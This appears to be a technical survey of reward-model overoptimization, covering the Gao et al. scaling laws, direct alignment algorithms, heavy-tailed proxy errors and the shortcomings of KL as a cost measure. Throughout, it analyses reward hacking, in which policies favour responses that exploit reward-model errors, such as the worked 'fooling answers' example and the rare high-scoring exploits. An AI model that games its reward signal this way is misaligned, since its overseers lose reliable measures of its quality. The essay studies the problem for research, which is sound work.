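Stiennon and colleagues saw this decline with human judges in 2020, but mapping the curve in detail takes more human judgments than most researchers can afford. Gao and colleagues replaced the judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They labelled pairs of responses by preferring the one with the higher gold score, and trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. Then they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using PPO and best-of-n, and scored the resulting responses with the gold model. They shifted the scores so that the initial policy averages zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

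Two formulas fitted the gold curves. Writing d for √KL, and a and b for the fitted coefficients, they are

best-of-n: gold = d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold = d·(a − b·log d).

Each method and each proxy has its own a and b. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n, a − 2b·d = 0, so d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning, a − b·log d − b = 0, so d = e^(a/b − 1). The table shows both calculations with invented coefficients.

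| | Best-of-n (a = 0.8, b = 0.2) | Reinforcement learning (a = 0.5, b = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | 2 | 4.48 |
| KL at the peak | 4 nats | 20.1 nats |
| Gold reward at the peak | a²/(4b) = 0.80 | b·d = 0.90 |
| KL at which the gain is gone | 16 nats | 148 nats |

The best-of-n score peaks at d = a/(2b), which a caption in the paper wrongly gives as the maximum score itself. Whatever the coefficients, best-of-n loses its whole gain at four times the KL at its peak, and reinforcement learning loses its whole gain at e² (about 7.4) times the KL at its peak.

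Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error, so a good fit alone would be weak evidence. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). As they note, the RL formula can't be right near zero KL, because its slope there is infinite. With a gold-reward variance of 1, the square-root law limits any policy's gain to about 1.41·d at small KL.

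The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. For reinforcement learning, a was the same for all sizes, while b fell as the proxy grew. The peak is very sensitive to b. In the table's example, lowering b from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises the gold reward there from 0.90 to 1.55, so a small error in the fit can put the estimated best stopping point far from the true one.

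More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A policy of 6 billion parameters started from a higher score than the smaller one and gained less from optimization. Its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

### What the KL penalty did

PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve gold reward and to degrade it. Gao and colleagues explain that best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, so its KL grows roughly as log n, while each PPO step starts from the policy left by the previous step, and KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The two methods looked much more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, though PPO began with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward and later peaked at a higher gold score.

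This difference is one reason for their warning against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across methods, though KL gives clean trends within one method. Another reason is that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot while adding little KL. A peak at lower KL for best-of-n therefore doesn't show that it is the riskier method.

The KL-penalty runs in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* show most clearly how the proxy and gold plots can differ. The paper trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy reward model of the same size, using several values of the KL coefficient. The penalty raised the proxy reward that PPO reached at a given KL, so the penalized runs look more efficient on a proxy plot. But every run followed the same curve of gold reward against KL, and a stronger penalty only made the run stop earlier along it.

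The extra proxy reward brought no measurable gain in gold reward. This weakens the usual argument that the penalty protects against errors in the reward model, since stopping early gave the same protection. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments. The finding may not carry over to other algorithms, because they report some evidence that it is particularly sensitive to training settings, and PPO's clipping already slows the policy's movement.

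Their formula also predicts a benefit from retraining the reward model during optimization. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and a and b stay the same in every round, the total is

k·(d/k)·(a − b·log(d/k)) = d·(a − b·log d) + b·d·log k.

Four rounds would add 1.24 to the example's peak of 0.90. That seems too good to rely on. They didn't test the prediction, and it assumes that distances in √KL add across rounds.

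The larger limitation is that the gold model has the same architecture as the proxies, so they may share mistakes that people would notice. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a reason the results might not transfer to real preferences.

### Algorithms without a separate reward model

DPO's results get worse with too much KL, even though it trains directly on preference pairs and so has no separate proxy to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. All three methods use the same log ratios but different loss functions. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, with seven values of β for each combination of method and model size. In place of gold reward, they used the win rate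 against the dataset's summaries, as judged by GPT-4.

Win rate rose and then fell as KL grew, for all three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC). With a weak KL constraint, the 6.9-billion-parameter models usually did best after training on a quarter of the data, then declined as KL kept rising. The smallest model moved furthest from the reference model, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately. IPO declined least, with little or no decline at the largest size. Each win rate comes from 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the evidence for a decline comes from the repeated pattern across runs rather than any single drop. DPO and SLiC gave similar curves with a Gemma model on Anthropic's dialogue data.

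The reinforcement-learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in √KL, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The data therefore confirm the hump but aren't enough to choose between the two formulas. *RePO* (2025), which presents a method that needs no reference model, reports a good fit with the average implicit reward margin in place of √KL, so a developer can't use its curve to determine how much KL is safe.

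Length was an obvious possible cause of the decline, since DPO tends to produce longer and longer responses. Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. It changed the trade-off between win rate and KL but didn't stop the decline, and may have made it worse. At low KL, the penalized model had a lower win rate than the ordinary one, but a higher win rate after correcting for length. Length also explained more of the variation in log ratios for small models and at small KL budgets, so they suggested that a model with little capacity learns the simplest features first.

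They attribute the decline to preference pairs leaving most of the policy undetermined. Suppose a reference model gives responses A, B and C equally often, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever A and B are equally likely. A policy that gives A and B half of the time each therefore minimizes the loss, but so does one that gives them 1% of the time each and C 98% of the time, even though the data contain no votes on C. The first policy's KL divergence from the reference is 0.41 nats, and the second's is 0.99. In a toy problem with a single preference pair, training with each of the three losses moved substantial probability onto sequences that weren't in the data.

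### Gold reward under perfect optimization

A bad optimizer isn't needed for gold reward to fall. The covariance formula of Monteiro Paes and colleagues makes this exact. With the proxy reward p in the weights and the gold reward g as the measured reward, it becomes

gold gain = Cov_ref(g, exp(p/β)/Z).

Differentiating with respect to 1/β gives Cov(g, p), where the covariance is now over the tilted policy's own responses. The KL grows at the rate Var(p)/β, so along the curve

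slope of gold reward against KL = β·Cov(g, p)/Var(p).

The slope of the gold curve is β, the slope of the proxy's own curve, multiplied by the slope of a regression of gold reward on proxy reward, fitted to the current policy's responses. Gold reward rises as long as responses with higher proxy reward tend to have higher gold reward, and it peaks when the covariance between the two rewards across the policy's responses reaches zero.

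For example, a reference model might give three kinds of response. Plain answers make up 70% of responses and get a proxy reward and a gold reward of 0. Good answers make up 29% and get 1 on both. The other 1% are answers that exploit errors in the reward model, which get a proxy reward of 2 and a gold reward of −1.

| β | Plain, good, fooling | Proxy reward | Gold reward | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
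| infinite | 0.70, 0.29, 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.45, 0.50, 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| 0.635 | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.21, 0.63, 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 0.04, 0.49, 0.47 | 1.43 | 0.02 | 1.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.00, 0.16, 0.83 | 1.83 | −0.67 | 3.58 |

Gold reward peaks at a KL of 0.41 nats and falls back to its starting value by 1.32 nats, even though the policy in every row is optimal for the proxy reward at its KL. At first the policy mostly replaces plain answers with good ones, but later it replaces good answers with ones that the proxy reward model overrates.

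Now suppose that an algorithm that optimizes the proxy less efficiently also ends at 1.95 nats, but with the mix of answers from the β = 0.635 row. The other 1.54 nats come from favouring particular wordings, which changes neither reward. Its proxy reward is lower than the perfect optimizer's (0.80 against 1.43), but its gold reward is higher (0.50 against 0.02), so the ranking of the two algorithms reverses between the proxy plot and the gold plot.

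Random noise in the proxy doesn't produce a peak in gold reward. If gold reward is normally distributed and the proxy adds independent normal noise, the slope of gold reward regressed on proxy reward is constant and equals gold variance divided by proxy variance. Gold reward therefore keeps rising, but more slowly than the proxy. Gao and colleagues make the same argument and conclude that something else must cause the declines in their data. They expect the main cause to be the proxy's failure on responses unlike those it was trained on.

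Monteiro Paes and colleagues also compare a policy trained on the proxy with one trained on gold reward at the same β. They conclude that the loss in gold reward grows as β falls, but this doesn't hold when the error is independent of gold reward. The weight then splits into a gold part and an error part, so the loss is zero at every β, but the policy trained on the proxy has a higher KL. With normal rewards, a gold variance of 1, an error variance of 1 and β = 1, both policies gain 1.0 in gold reward, but the KL is 0.5 nats when training on gold and 1.0 when training on the proxy. Comparing only their gold reward at the same β hides this extra KL. The formula from Monteiro Paes and colleagues does describe severe reward hacking when the errors favour bad responses, as in the table.

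### Ensembles and more preference data

One remedy is to train several reward models and average their scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as the number n of models grows, the gold reward from training on the average approaches the gold reward from training on the true reward, with a gap that shrinks as 1/√n. The proof holds β fixed and assumes that rewards are bounded and that the models are independent draws whose errors average to zero on every response. The last assumption is the one to worry about, because models trained on the same preferences probably share many errors. Averaging would correct the score of the fooling answers to the true −1 if half of the models gave them 2 and half gave them −4, but not if every model gave them 2. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave systematic bias to future work. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), a paper on robot planning, lists weight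 averaging and constraints among the other mitigations that researchers have tried.

More data is the other remedy, but Gao and colleagues found no clean law for its effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one in which the best achievable gold gain grows as √min(log M, KL), where M is the number of comparisons. Under this law, a developer should let KL grow in step with log M, so 500 times as many comparisons would justify only about 6.2 more nats of KL.

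The theory treats the reward of each response as an independent draw from a normal distribution. Comparisons then give no information about responses outside the dataset, so training amounts to picking the best of the compared responses. Real reward models generalize, but the theory represents this only with a single parameter for how many of the compared responses suit a new prompt.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label between 600 and 300,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the labels. For each of 128 new prompts, they applied best-of-n and exact tilting to a pool of 8,192 responses. Peak gold gain followed √log M closely, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy on noiseless labels. For the same proxy, log M fitted almost as well on noiseless labels, with an R² of 0.990, and slightly better than √log M on noisy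 ones. Growth proportional to M or √M fitted much worse. The experiment therefore shows strongly diminishing returns from data but does not settle their exact form.

The theory also explains the ceiling on gold reward, but not the decline after it. The proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate of gold reward given the data, and a policy that optimizes such an estimate never loses gold reward on average by using more KL. A decline requires a reward model that is overconfident about some responses. The paper leaves trained policies and human preferences to future work, so the law has not yet been tested on PPO or GRPO.

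*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) derives a similar pattern from theory alone. In its model, some proxy always improves on the starting policy if a KL penalty limits optimization enough. However, a sufficiently capable optimizer causes catastrophe unless the proxy encodes an enormous amount of information about the true goal.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A low KL protects gold reward only if extreme errors in the proxy are rare enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study proxies with heavy-tailed errors, where the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential in x. They prove that for any target proxy reward and any positive limit on KL, some policy reaches the target within the limit when the proxy has such errors.

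The construction makes a few extreme responses slightly less rare. Suppose the reference model produces an error above x with probability 1/x³, for x of at least 1. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses and average 1,500. A policy that gives such responses 1% of the time raises the mean proxy reward by about 15. Its KL is

0.01·log(0.01/10⁻⁹) + 0.99·log 0.99 = 0.15 nats.

Targeting larger errors raises the proxy reward with even less KL. Errors above a million average 1.5 million, so a policy that produces them once in 10,000 responses adds 150 to the proxy reward at a KL of only 0.003 nats. Gold reward hardly changes, because the policy behaves like the reference model the rest of the time. If gold reward has light tails, the most it can change shrinks to zero as the KL does. The optimal curve for the proxy is useless for comparison here, because Z is infinite and the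 curve is vertical at zero KL.

The result requires a heavy-tailed proxy and a light-tailed gold reward, but the error need not be independent of quality. It shows that such policies exist, but training may never find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty, reward and KL would more likely grow together, possibly with gold reward rising too. They expect more trouble when developers cap KL or steer it to a target, because a policy can then raise its proxy score by making rare exploits more extreme. They support this with a toy model but don't prove it.

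With light-tailed errors that are independent of gold reward, they prove the opposite, that gold reward grows without limit as β falls, if it has no upper bound. Their counterexample shows that the result requires independence. In it, gold reward is standard normal, and the proxy adds noise with variance 4 only to responses with gold reward between −1 and 1. The noise has mean zero at every level of gold reward, yet the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from these responses. They say that gold reward then tends to 0 under strong optimization. It actually tends to 1, because noisy responses with higher gold reward need less noise to reach a high score, but it stays bounded, so the result still fails without independence.

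Real reward models look light-tailed so far. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with Starling 7B-alpha, a public reward model, and found a roughly normal distribution. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would take 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the mean reward by only about 0.026. This evidence is reassuring but limited, since a sample of 16,000 would probably miss an exploit that appears once in a billion responses, and they acknowledge that their search covered a tiny part of the space. Given these results, heavy tails probably don't explain the falls in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to errors that depend on quality.

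Later theory refines the conditions. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes results in which optimization keeps helping if gold reward has a heavier tail than the error, but becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail gets heavier. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in a response's probability more heavily. For a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, a fixed divergence budget then bounds proxy reward. This limits how much a policy can exploit the proxy, but does not guarantee that gold reward improves.

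### What each plot measures

A proxy plot takes the reward as given, so it measures only the optimizer. A gold plot measures the optimizer and the reward model together. At any KL, a policy's shortfall from the best possible gold reward splits into two parts:

- the best possible gold reward minus the gold reward of a perfect proxy optimizer, which is the loss due to the reward model and is never negative;
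- the gold reward of the perfect proxy optimizer minus that of the actual policy, which is due to the optimizer and can have either sign.

In the three-answer example at 1.95 nats, a policy trained on gold reward could give a good answer every time, for a gold reward of 1. The perfect proxy optimizer gets 0.02 and the clumsy one gets 0.50. Using the reward model therefore loses 0.98 under perfect optimization, and the clumsy algorithm avoids 0.48 of that loss by optimizing badly, which leaves it 0.50 short.

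That advantage disappears with a better reward model. If both algorithms trained on the gold reward, and the clumsy one still wasted 1.54 of its 1.95 nats on wordings, it would reach at most 0.73 while the perfect optimizer reached 1. A researcher who sees one algorithm beat another on gold reward should therefore check the proxy plot from the same runs. If the winner is behind on that plot, its lead may disappear when the reward model improves.

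## What KL leaves out as a measure of cost

Proxy plots and gold plots both have KL on the horizontal axis, so two policies with the same KL count as having the same cost. This is true by definition for the training objective, which subtracts β·KL from the reward. But a developer usually cares about other costs, such as lost skills or variety, and KL is a good measure of cost only if it tracks them.

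### KL as a predictor of forgetting

The best evidence that it does comes from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), a study of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a model learns a new task. The researchers trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different settings on mathematics, science questions or tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning on correct examples or GRPO with no KL penalty. They then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept more of their earlier skills.

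One experiment tested what predicts forgetting, using a small network that had learned to tell odd digits from even ones and to classify pictures of clothes. The network was then trained further on the digits alone, and the experiment measured how much it forgot about clothes. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many policies could score perfectly. A quadratic curve in KL(π_ref‖π), measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both training methods. KL(π‖π_ref), the direction used in reward–KL plots, explained 93%, and changes in the network's weights explained at most 58%.

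They also fine-tuned the network on labels computed to be always correct while staying as close as possible to its original predictions. This supervised model forgot less than the one trained with reinforcement learning, which suggests that the final distribution matters more than the algorithm that produced it.

The fit for language models was weaker, with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the unexplained variance to noise and point out that the residuals average zero, but the residuals of an ordinary least-squares fit always do. They also say they have no mechanism for the effect and haven't tested it on the largest models.

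Later results are mixed. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that safety and helpfulness rewards both fell as fine-tuning increased the per-token KL from the starting model. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) fine-tuned two models on synthetic news or biomedical documents and reported eight correlations between per-token KL and declines in instruction-following or mathematics performance, ranging from −0.55 to +0.54. Each correlation was computed from only six models and would need a magnitude above about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, so the experiment neither confirms nor refutes the law.

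Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report a case where KL gives the wrong ranking. They fine-tuned the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions, then continued from that checkpoint with reinforcement learning. The final model had a larger KL from the original than the supervised checkpoint did, yet it kept more earlier skills. It also kept about 68% of the attention heads that the original model used for the task, compared with 52% for the supervised checkpoint. They measured KL on the benchmarks for earlier skills instead of on the new task, so this is not a direct test of the law. The result still counts against treating KL as a measure of damage, because damage to earlier skills would show up on those benchmarks.

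### Length

Because KL is summed over tokens, a divergence of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 4 nats in a 200-token answer and 80 nats in a 4,000-token chain of reasoning.

Making responses longer adds little KL by itself. Suppose the reference model stops after each token with probability 1%, for a mean length of 100 tokens, and the policy stops with probability 0.5%, for a mean of 200. If nothing else changes, the KL is only 0.31 nats. But every other per-token change now contributes twice as much KL, so a style change that added 2 nats at the original length adds 4 at the new one, for a total of about 4.3 nats.

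Whether that extra KL should count depends on what the plot is for. The total is the right number for judging how unlikely the whole response was under the reference model, but it is a poor guide to how differently the policy behaves at a typical step. According to *ARMOR* (2026), work on reasoning often puts the KL term in the loss instead of the reward, to avoid penalizing long responses.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) treats the growth of KL with response length as protection against collapse. Its reward is agreement with the majority answer, which a policy could earn by abandoning reasoning and always giving the same answer. The paper argues that this would change a constant fraction of the reasoning tokens, so KL would grow in proportion to the length. This assumes that the length stays fixed. A policy can also collapse by reasoning less, and in the stopping example, halving the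 mean length from 200 tokens to 100 produces a KL of only 0.19 nats.

### Averages over prompts

Suppose one policy diverges from the reference model by 2 nats on each of 1,000 test prompts. Another diverges by 100 nats on 20 of them and matches the reference model on the other 980. Both have an average KL of 2 nats, but on those 20 prompts the second policy produces text that the reference model would almost never produce.

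The optimal policy also diverges more on prompts where it can gain more reward, so uneven KL across prompts isn't wasteful in itself. But the mean can't distinguish a policy that learned to solve 20 hard problems from one that started failing on 20 ordinary requests. Publishing the 99th percentile of KL across prompts alongside the mean would at least help readers see where to look.

### Dropped responses and lost diversity

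A policy that drops a share q of the reference model's responses and keeps the rest in the same proportions has a KL of −log(1 − q) from the reference. Dropping 1% of responses gives a KL of about 0.01 nats, whether they were gibberish or the only answers written for beginners.

Two policies can also have the same reward and the same KL but differ greatly in variety. Suppose a reference model answers a problem incorrectly half of the time. It answers correctly with one common method 25% of the time, and with each of 25 rarer methods 1% of the time. A policy that always uses the common method and a policy that chooses evenly among the 25 rarer methods are both always correct, and both have a KL of log 4 from the reference model.

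- Policy A always uses the common method. Its reward is 1 and its KL is log(1/0.25) = 1.386 nats.
- Policy B never uses the common method and picks each of the rare ones 4% of the time. Its reward is 1 and its KL is log(0.04/0.01) = 1.386 nats.

In 25 attempts, policy A uses one method and policy B uses about 16, yet both have the same KL. An identity in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows why. KL is the policy's average surprise under the reference model, −Σ π·log π_ref, minus the policy's entropy, a standard measure of variety. Policy B has 3.22 nats more entropy than A, but its average surprise is also 3.22 nats higher because its methods are rarer under the reference model, so the differences cancel.

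The same paper argues that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because the tilted optimum gives some probability to every response that has some under the reference model, but that probability can be negligible. At β = 0.05, if one response scores one point lower than another, its probability relative to the better one is 485 million times smaller than under the reference model.

Training can also lose variety that the objective would have kept. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with rewards of 0 or 1, reinforcement learning ends at the always-correct policy with the lowest KL, which keeps the reference model's proportions among correct answers. Their proof assumes that each update almost fully refits the policy to its own correct responses, which ordinary small gradient steps don't do. Suppose the reference model gives one correct answer 8% of the time, another 2%, and a wrong one 90%, and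 that each answer has its own parameter. Following the exact gradient raises the probability of the likelier correct answer faster. By the time the success rate reaches 99%, the second answer has fallen from 20% of correct answers to 1.1%, and the KL is 2.40 nats, compared with the minimum of 2.22 for that success rate. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports the same tendency in its experiments, where diversity kept declining without a KL penalty.

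### Other measures on the horizontal axis

One response is to replace KL with another f-divergence. This family takes the ratio π/π_ref for each response, applies a convex function f, and averages over the reference model's responses. KL(π‖π_ref), KL(π_ref‖π) and chi-squared, which averages (π/π_ref − 1)², all belong to it. The choice can reverse a ranking:

| Policy | KL(π‖π_ref) | KL(π_ref‖π) | Chi-squared |
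|---|---|---|---|
| Drops half of the reference model's responses | 0.693 | infinite | 1 |
| Gives a one-in-a-million response 6.8% of the time | 0.693 | 0.071 | about 4,650 |

If both policies earn the same reward, they tie on the usual plot of reward against KL(π‖π_ref). The second policy comes out far ahead if divergence is measured by KL(π_ref‖π) instead, and the first does if it is measured by chi-squared.

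Chi-squared suits a developer who worries about exploits. A policy's reward gain is at most the standard deviation of the reward under the reference model times the square root of chi-squared, so the heavy-tailed exploits described earlier, which need little KL, require a large chi-squared. The policy that gave one-in-a-billion responses 1% of the time had a KL of 0.15 nats from the reference model but a chi-squared of about 100,000. Aminian and colleagues use a closely related quantity, the sum of π²/π_ref, to measure how well the reference model covers the responses that a policy needs. They also describe earlier work that used a chi-squared penalty against over-optimization in best-of-n.

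Changing the divergence doesn't always change the result. Rafailov and colleagues also plotted their win rates against an approximation of KL(π_ref‖π) and found the same rise and fall. Every f-divergence gives policies A and B the same score, because both have a ratio of 4 on a quarter of the reference model's responses and 0 on the rest. Detecting the difference between them takes a direct measure of variety, such as entropy or the number of distinct methods.

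A method's name can also be misleading. The f-divergence in Haldar and colleagues' f-GRPO is between above-average and below-average responses, so it doesn't measure distance from the reference model.

Capability benchmarks measure the loss of earlier skills directly, so they don't require choosing a divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues, for example, plot accuracy on the new task against accuracy on earlier ones. In the experiment by Rojas Nunez and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning looks more efficient than reinforcement learning when KL is the axis. A plot of new-task accuracy against earlier-task accuracy would instead show a trade-off, because supervised fine-tuning learned the new task faster and reinforcement learning kept more of the earlier skills. However, benchmarks miss losses in any skill that nobody thought to test.

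### Penalizing the other direction

Researchers disagree about whether changing the penalty preserves diversity. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) found that training with KL(π‖π_ref), or with no KL term, lowered pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Models trained with KL(π‖π_ref) solved only about 85% of the problems outside the training domain that they could solve before. Penalizing KL(π_ref‖π) instead improved both pass@k and single-attempt accuracy. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found the opposite ranking on mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and suggests that KL(π_ref‖π) kept entropy higher than was useful.

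GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the usual intuition, that one direction of KL covers many kinds of response and the other picks one, doesn't transfer simply to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Each penalty defines its own optimal policy, and in the conference version they add that both policies tend to concentrate on a few kinds of response when the penalty is weak or correct answers earn equal rewards.

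The direction of the KL penalty matters a lot for graded rewards, and much less for choosing among answers that a checker marks as equally correct. If two answers earn the same reward, the optimum under either penalty keeps the reference model's ratio between them, so an answer that was 100 times rarer stays 100 times rarer. But if two answers are equally likely under the reference model and earn rewards of 1 and 0.9, with β = 0.01, penalizing KL(π‖π_ref) leaves the second answer with a probability of 0.005%, while penalizing KL(π_ref‖π) leaves it with 4.7%.

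### Reasoning training without a KL penalty

Training on checkable answers often uses no KL penalty. DAPO, a widely used successor to GRPO, removes it, as *ARMOR* notes. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped the penalty because two H100 processors didn't have enough memory for both the policy and the reference model. Researchers can still load the reference model after training, compute the KL of saved checkpoints, and plot reward against KL, but the plot may not be worth drawing.

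KL can still be worth measuring when training doesn't penalize it. The GRPO runs in *RL's Razor* had no KL penalty, yet KL still predicted much of the forgetting. If two runs start from the same model and reach equal accuracy with responses of similar length, but one ends at 5 nats and the other at 50, the second has made many changes that its accuracy didn't require.

The argument against using KL this way is that staying close to the reference model is desirable only if that model is good. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (October 2026) tests this on a half-billion-parameter model. It compares KL penalties of different strengths with replay, which trains the policy again on correct solutions it found earlier. The table shows the strongest penalty, β = 0.3.

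| Task and method | Diversity score | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan, KL penalty | 0.931 | 0.825 |
| PantryPlan, replay | 0.557 | 0.797 |
| MathIR, KL penalty | 0.099 | 0.207 |
| MathIR, replay | 0.039 | 0.816 |

On PantryPlan, the initial model already had a diversity score of 0.91, so staying close to it preserved valuable diversity. On MathIR, the same KL penalty kept a little more diversity but lost most of the correct answers. *Benefits and Pitfalls* likewise concludes from theory that the penalty helps when the base model is capable and can hold back learning when it is weak. In theorem proving, *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) raised the KL coefficient to 0.1, which stopped the success rate over many attempts from deteriorating but did not substantially improve it over the base model.

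The critics seem right that low KL shouldn't count as an achievement in this setting. That is a reason to change the plot rather than abandon it, and the simplest change is to put pass@k on the vertical axis. Suppose we test policies A and B on a harder problem that only one of the 26 methods solves, with each method equally likely to be the one that works. Both policies succeed 3.8% of the time on a single attempt, at the same KL. With 25 attempts, A still succeeds 3.8% of the time, while B succeeds 61%.
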